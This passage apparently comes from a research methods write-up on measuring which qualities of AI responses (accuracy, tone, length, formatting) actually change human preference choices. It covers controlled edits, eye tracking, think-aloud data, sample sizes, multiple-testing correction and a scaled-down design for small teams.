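| Changes choices, and people mention it | People are aware of its influence | Keep it |
| Changes choices, but few people mention it | They don't notice it, use other words for it or don't like to admit it | Add it, but don't call it their reason |
| People mention it, but it doesn't change choices | A rationalization, something they like but don't choose by, or a weak edit | Check the edit, then remove it |
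| People look at it, but it doesn't change choices | They read it and set it aside | Remove it |
| Predicts choices, but editing it has no effect | It accompanies the real cause | Remove it and look for the cause |
| Changes choices when edited, but doesn't predict ordinary ones | It rarely varies in ordinary answers, or the edit stood out | Keep it only for the conditions tested |
| No average effect, but an effect in some groups | People differ | Name the group |

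When the tests disagree, the result to rely on depends on the claim. Controlled edits are the best evidence for whether a quality changes choices, even if most readers say otherwise. Think-aloud recordings are better evidence for whether people think about tone, and here they support the claim that people do. Written reasons are enough to establish what people say about their choices. Gaze data can disprove a claim that people read something. Held-out prediction is enough if the goal is only to forecast choices between similar answers. Approval shows whether people accept an explanation, so it shouldn't outweigh any of the other tests on what happened while they were choosing.

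Some conflicting results justify a second interview, as with the person who reported ignoring the price but kept looking at it. Balcombe and colleagues suggest inviting people back to review their answers alongside their eye movements. The interview may reveal that the person understood "ignored" differently from the researchers. But the person could also offer a new rationalization, so the interview is better for explaining a conflict than for deciding which result is right.

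Reducing the table to one score per criterion can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the minimums for passing are 53% of choices predicted, 20% of readers writing or voicing the criterion, a gaze ratio of 1.2, an AMCE of 0.05, and approval 10 points above that of the false criteria. Accuracy would pass all six tests, tone five out of six, length only two out of five, and formatting none. A developer who went by these scores would make answers friendlier and leave the explanations short, and both decisions would be wrong. Weighting the tests differently could fix this example, but the right weights would depend on the claim, so the developer would still have to choose between the columns.

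### Sample sizes, thresholds and a fresh test

The edits need the most readers. With 240 readers judging 12 pairs each, and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reader, the standard error of each AMCE is about 0.019, so its range extends about 0.04 either side of the estimate. The researchers should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. If they choose 0.05, tone's range of −0.03 to +0.05 is only just within the limit, so they can call its average effect negligible. They couldn't say the same for formatting, because its range reaches 0.06. If they want to look at results before everyone has finished, they can use Molitor and colleagues' ranges, which also account for each person making several choices.

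The recordings can involve fewer people. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked 24 readers, and Wei and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking studies with 40 to 81 participants. With 40 readers, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. This sample is enough to distinguish accuracy from directness in the think-aloud column, but the difference between 55% and 35% could be chance.

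Testing many criteria makes false findings more likely. If five criteria had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. With 30 criteria it is 79%. The Holm correction orders the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a stricter threshold to the smaller ones. With five tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4 and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that fails. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, people who gave helpfulness a higher relative priority seemed to reward relevant responses more, with a p-value of 0.02. After Holm correction across seven qualities, the p-value was 0.15, too weak to count as a finding. The correction should cover every criterion the researchers tested, including those they later dropped.

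The corrected decomposition needs its own test, because the researchers have seen the results and fitted the list to them. They would collect 1,000 choices from new readers on the reserved prompts and use the same executor for both lists. Suppose the original list predicts 60% of these choices, length alone 61% and the corrected list 67%. The original list would then predict the choices no better than always picking the longer answer.

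Whether 67% is good depends on how consistent people are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same AI responses again three days later and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the repair readers were equally consistent, the best possible prediction would be right 68% to 80% of the time, depending on whether their uncertainty was concentrated in some pairs or spread evenly across all of them. This is only a rough guide, because those ten people could also answer "about the same". The repair study should therefore show its readers some pairs twice to measure their consistency.

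### A version for a small team

A small team can skip the eye tracker and most of the interviews, but it should keep the frozen list and the controlled edits. It could test only length and the two criteria most likely to affect what it builds. Each pair of responses would differ on all three attributes, with a separate coin toss deciding which response has each one. With 80 readers judging 12 pairs each, the ranges would extend about 0.05 either side of the estimates, on the same scale as the table. The team could detect effects as large as those of accuracy and length. If it found no effect of tone, it could report that, but it couldn't conclude that the effect is negligible.

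Readers can write a reason for their last pair with little extra work. The team should then ask whether they would have liked the answer to be shorter, longer or the same length. Length rarely comes up in general comments, and the PRISM results suggest that specific requests are more informative. Ten people thinking aloud would be too few for reliable percentages, but they might reveal a quality everyone had missed.

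Existing software can reduce the work. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes GenerativeConjoint, an open-source platform that uses generative AI to create the options for a conjoint experiment. Its trial study used pictures of care robots, so a team using generated text would still have to check that each edit changed only what was intended.

Webcam tracking is also fairly cheap. *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) used an online service to record which products shoppers looked at, but products are much larger than the words in an answer. If an answer is long enough to need scrolling, the team could record the mouse, as Chang and colleagues did, to check whether readers reached a safety step at the end.
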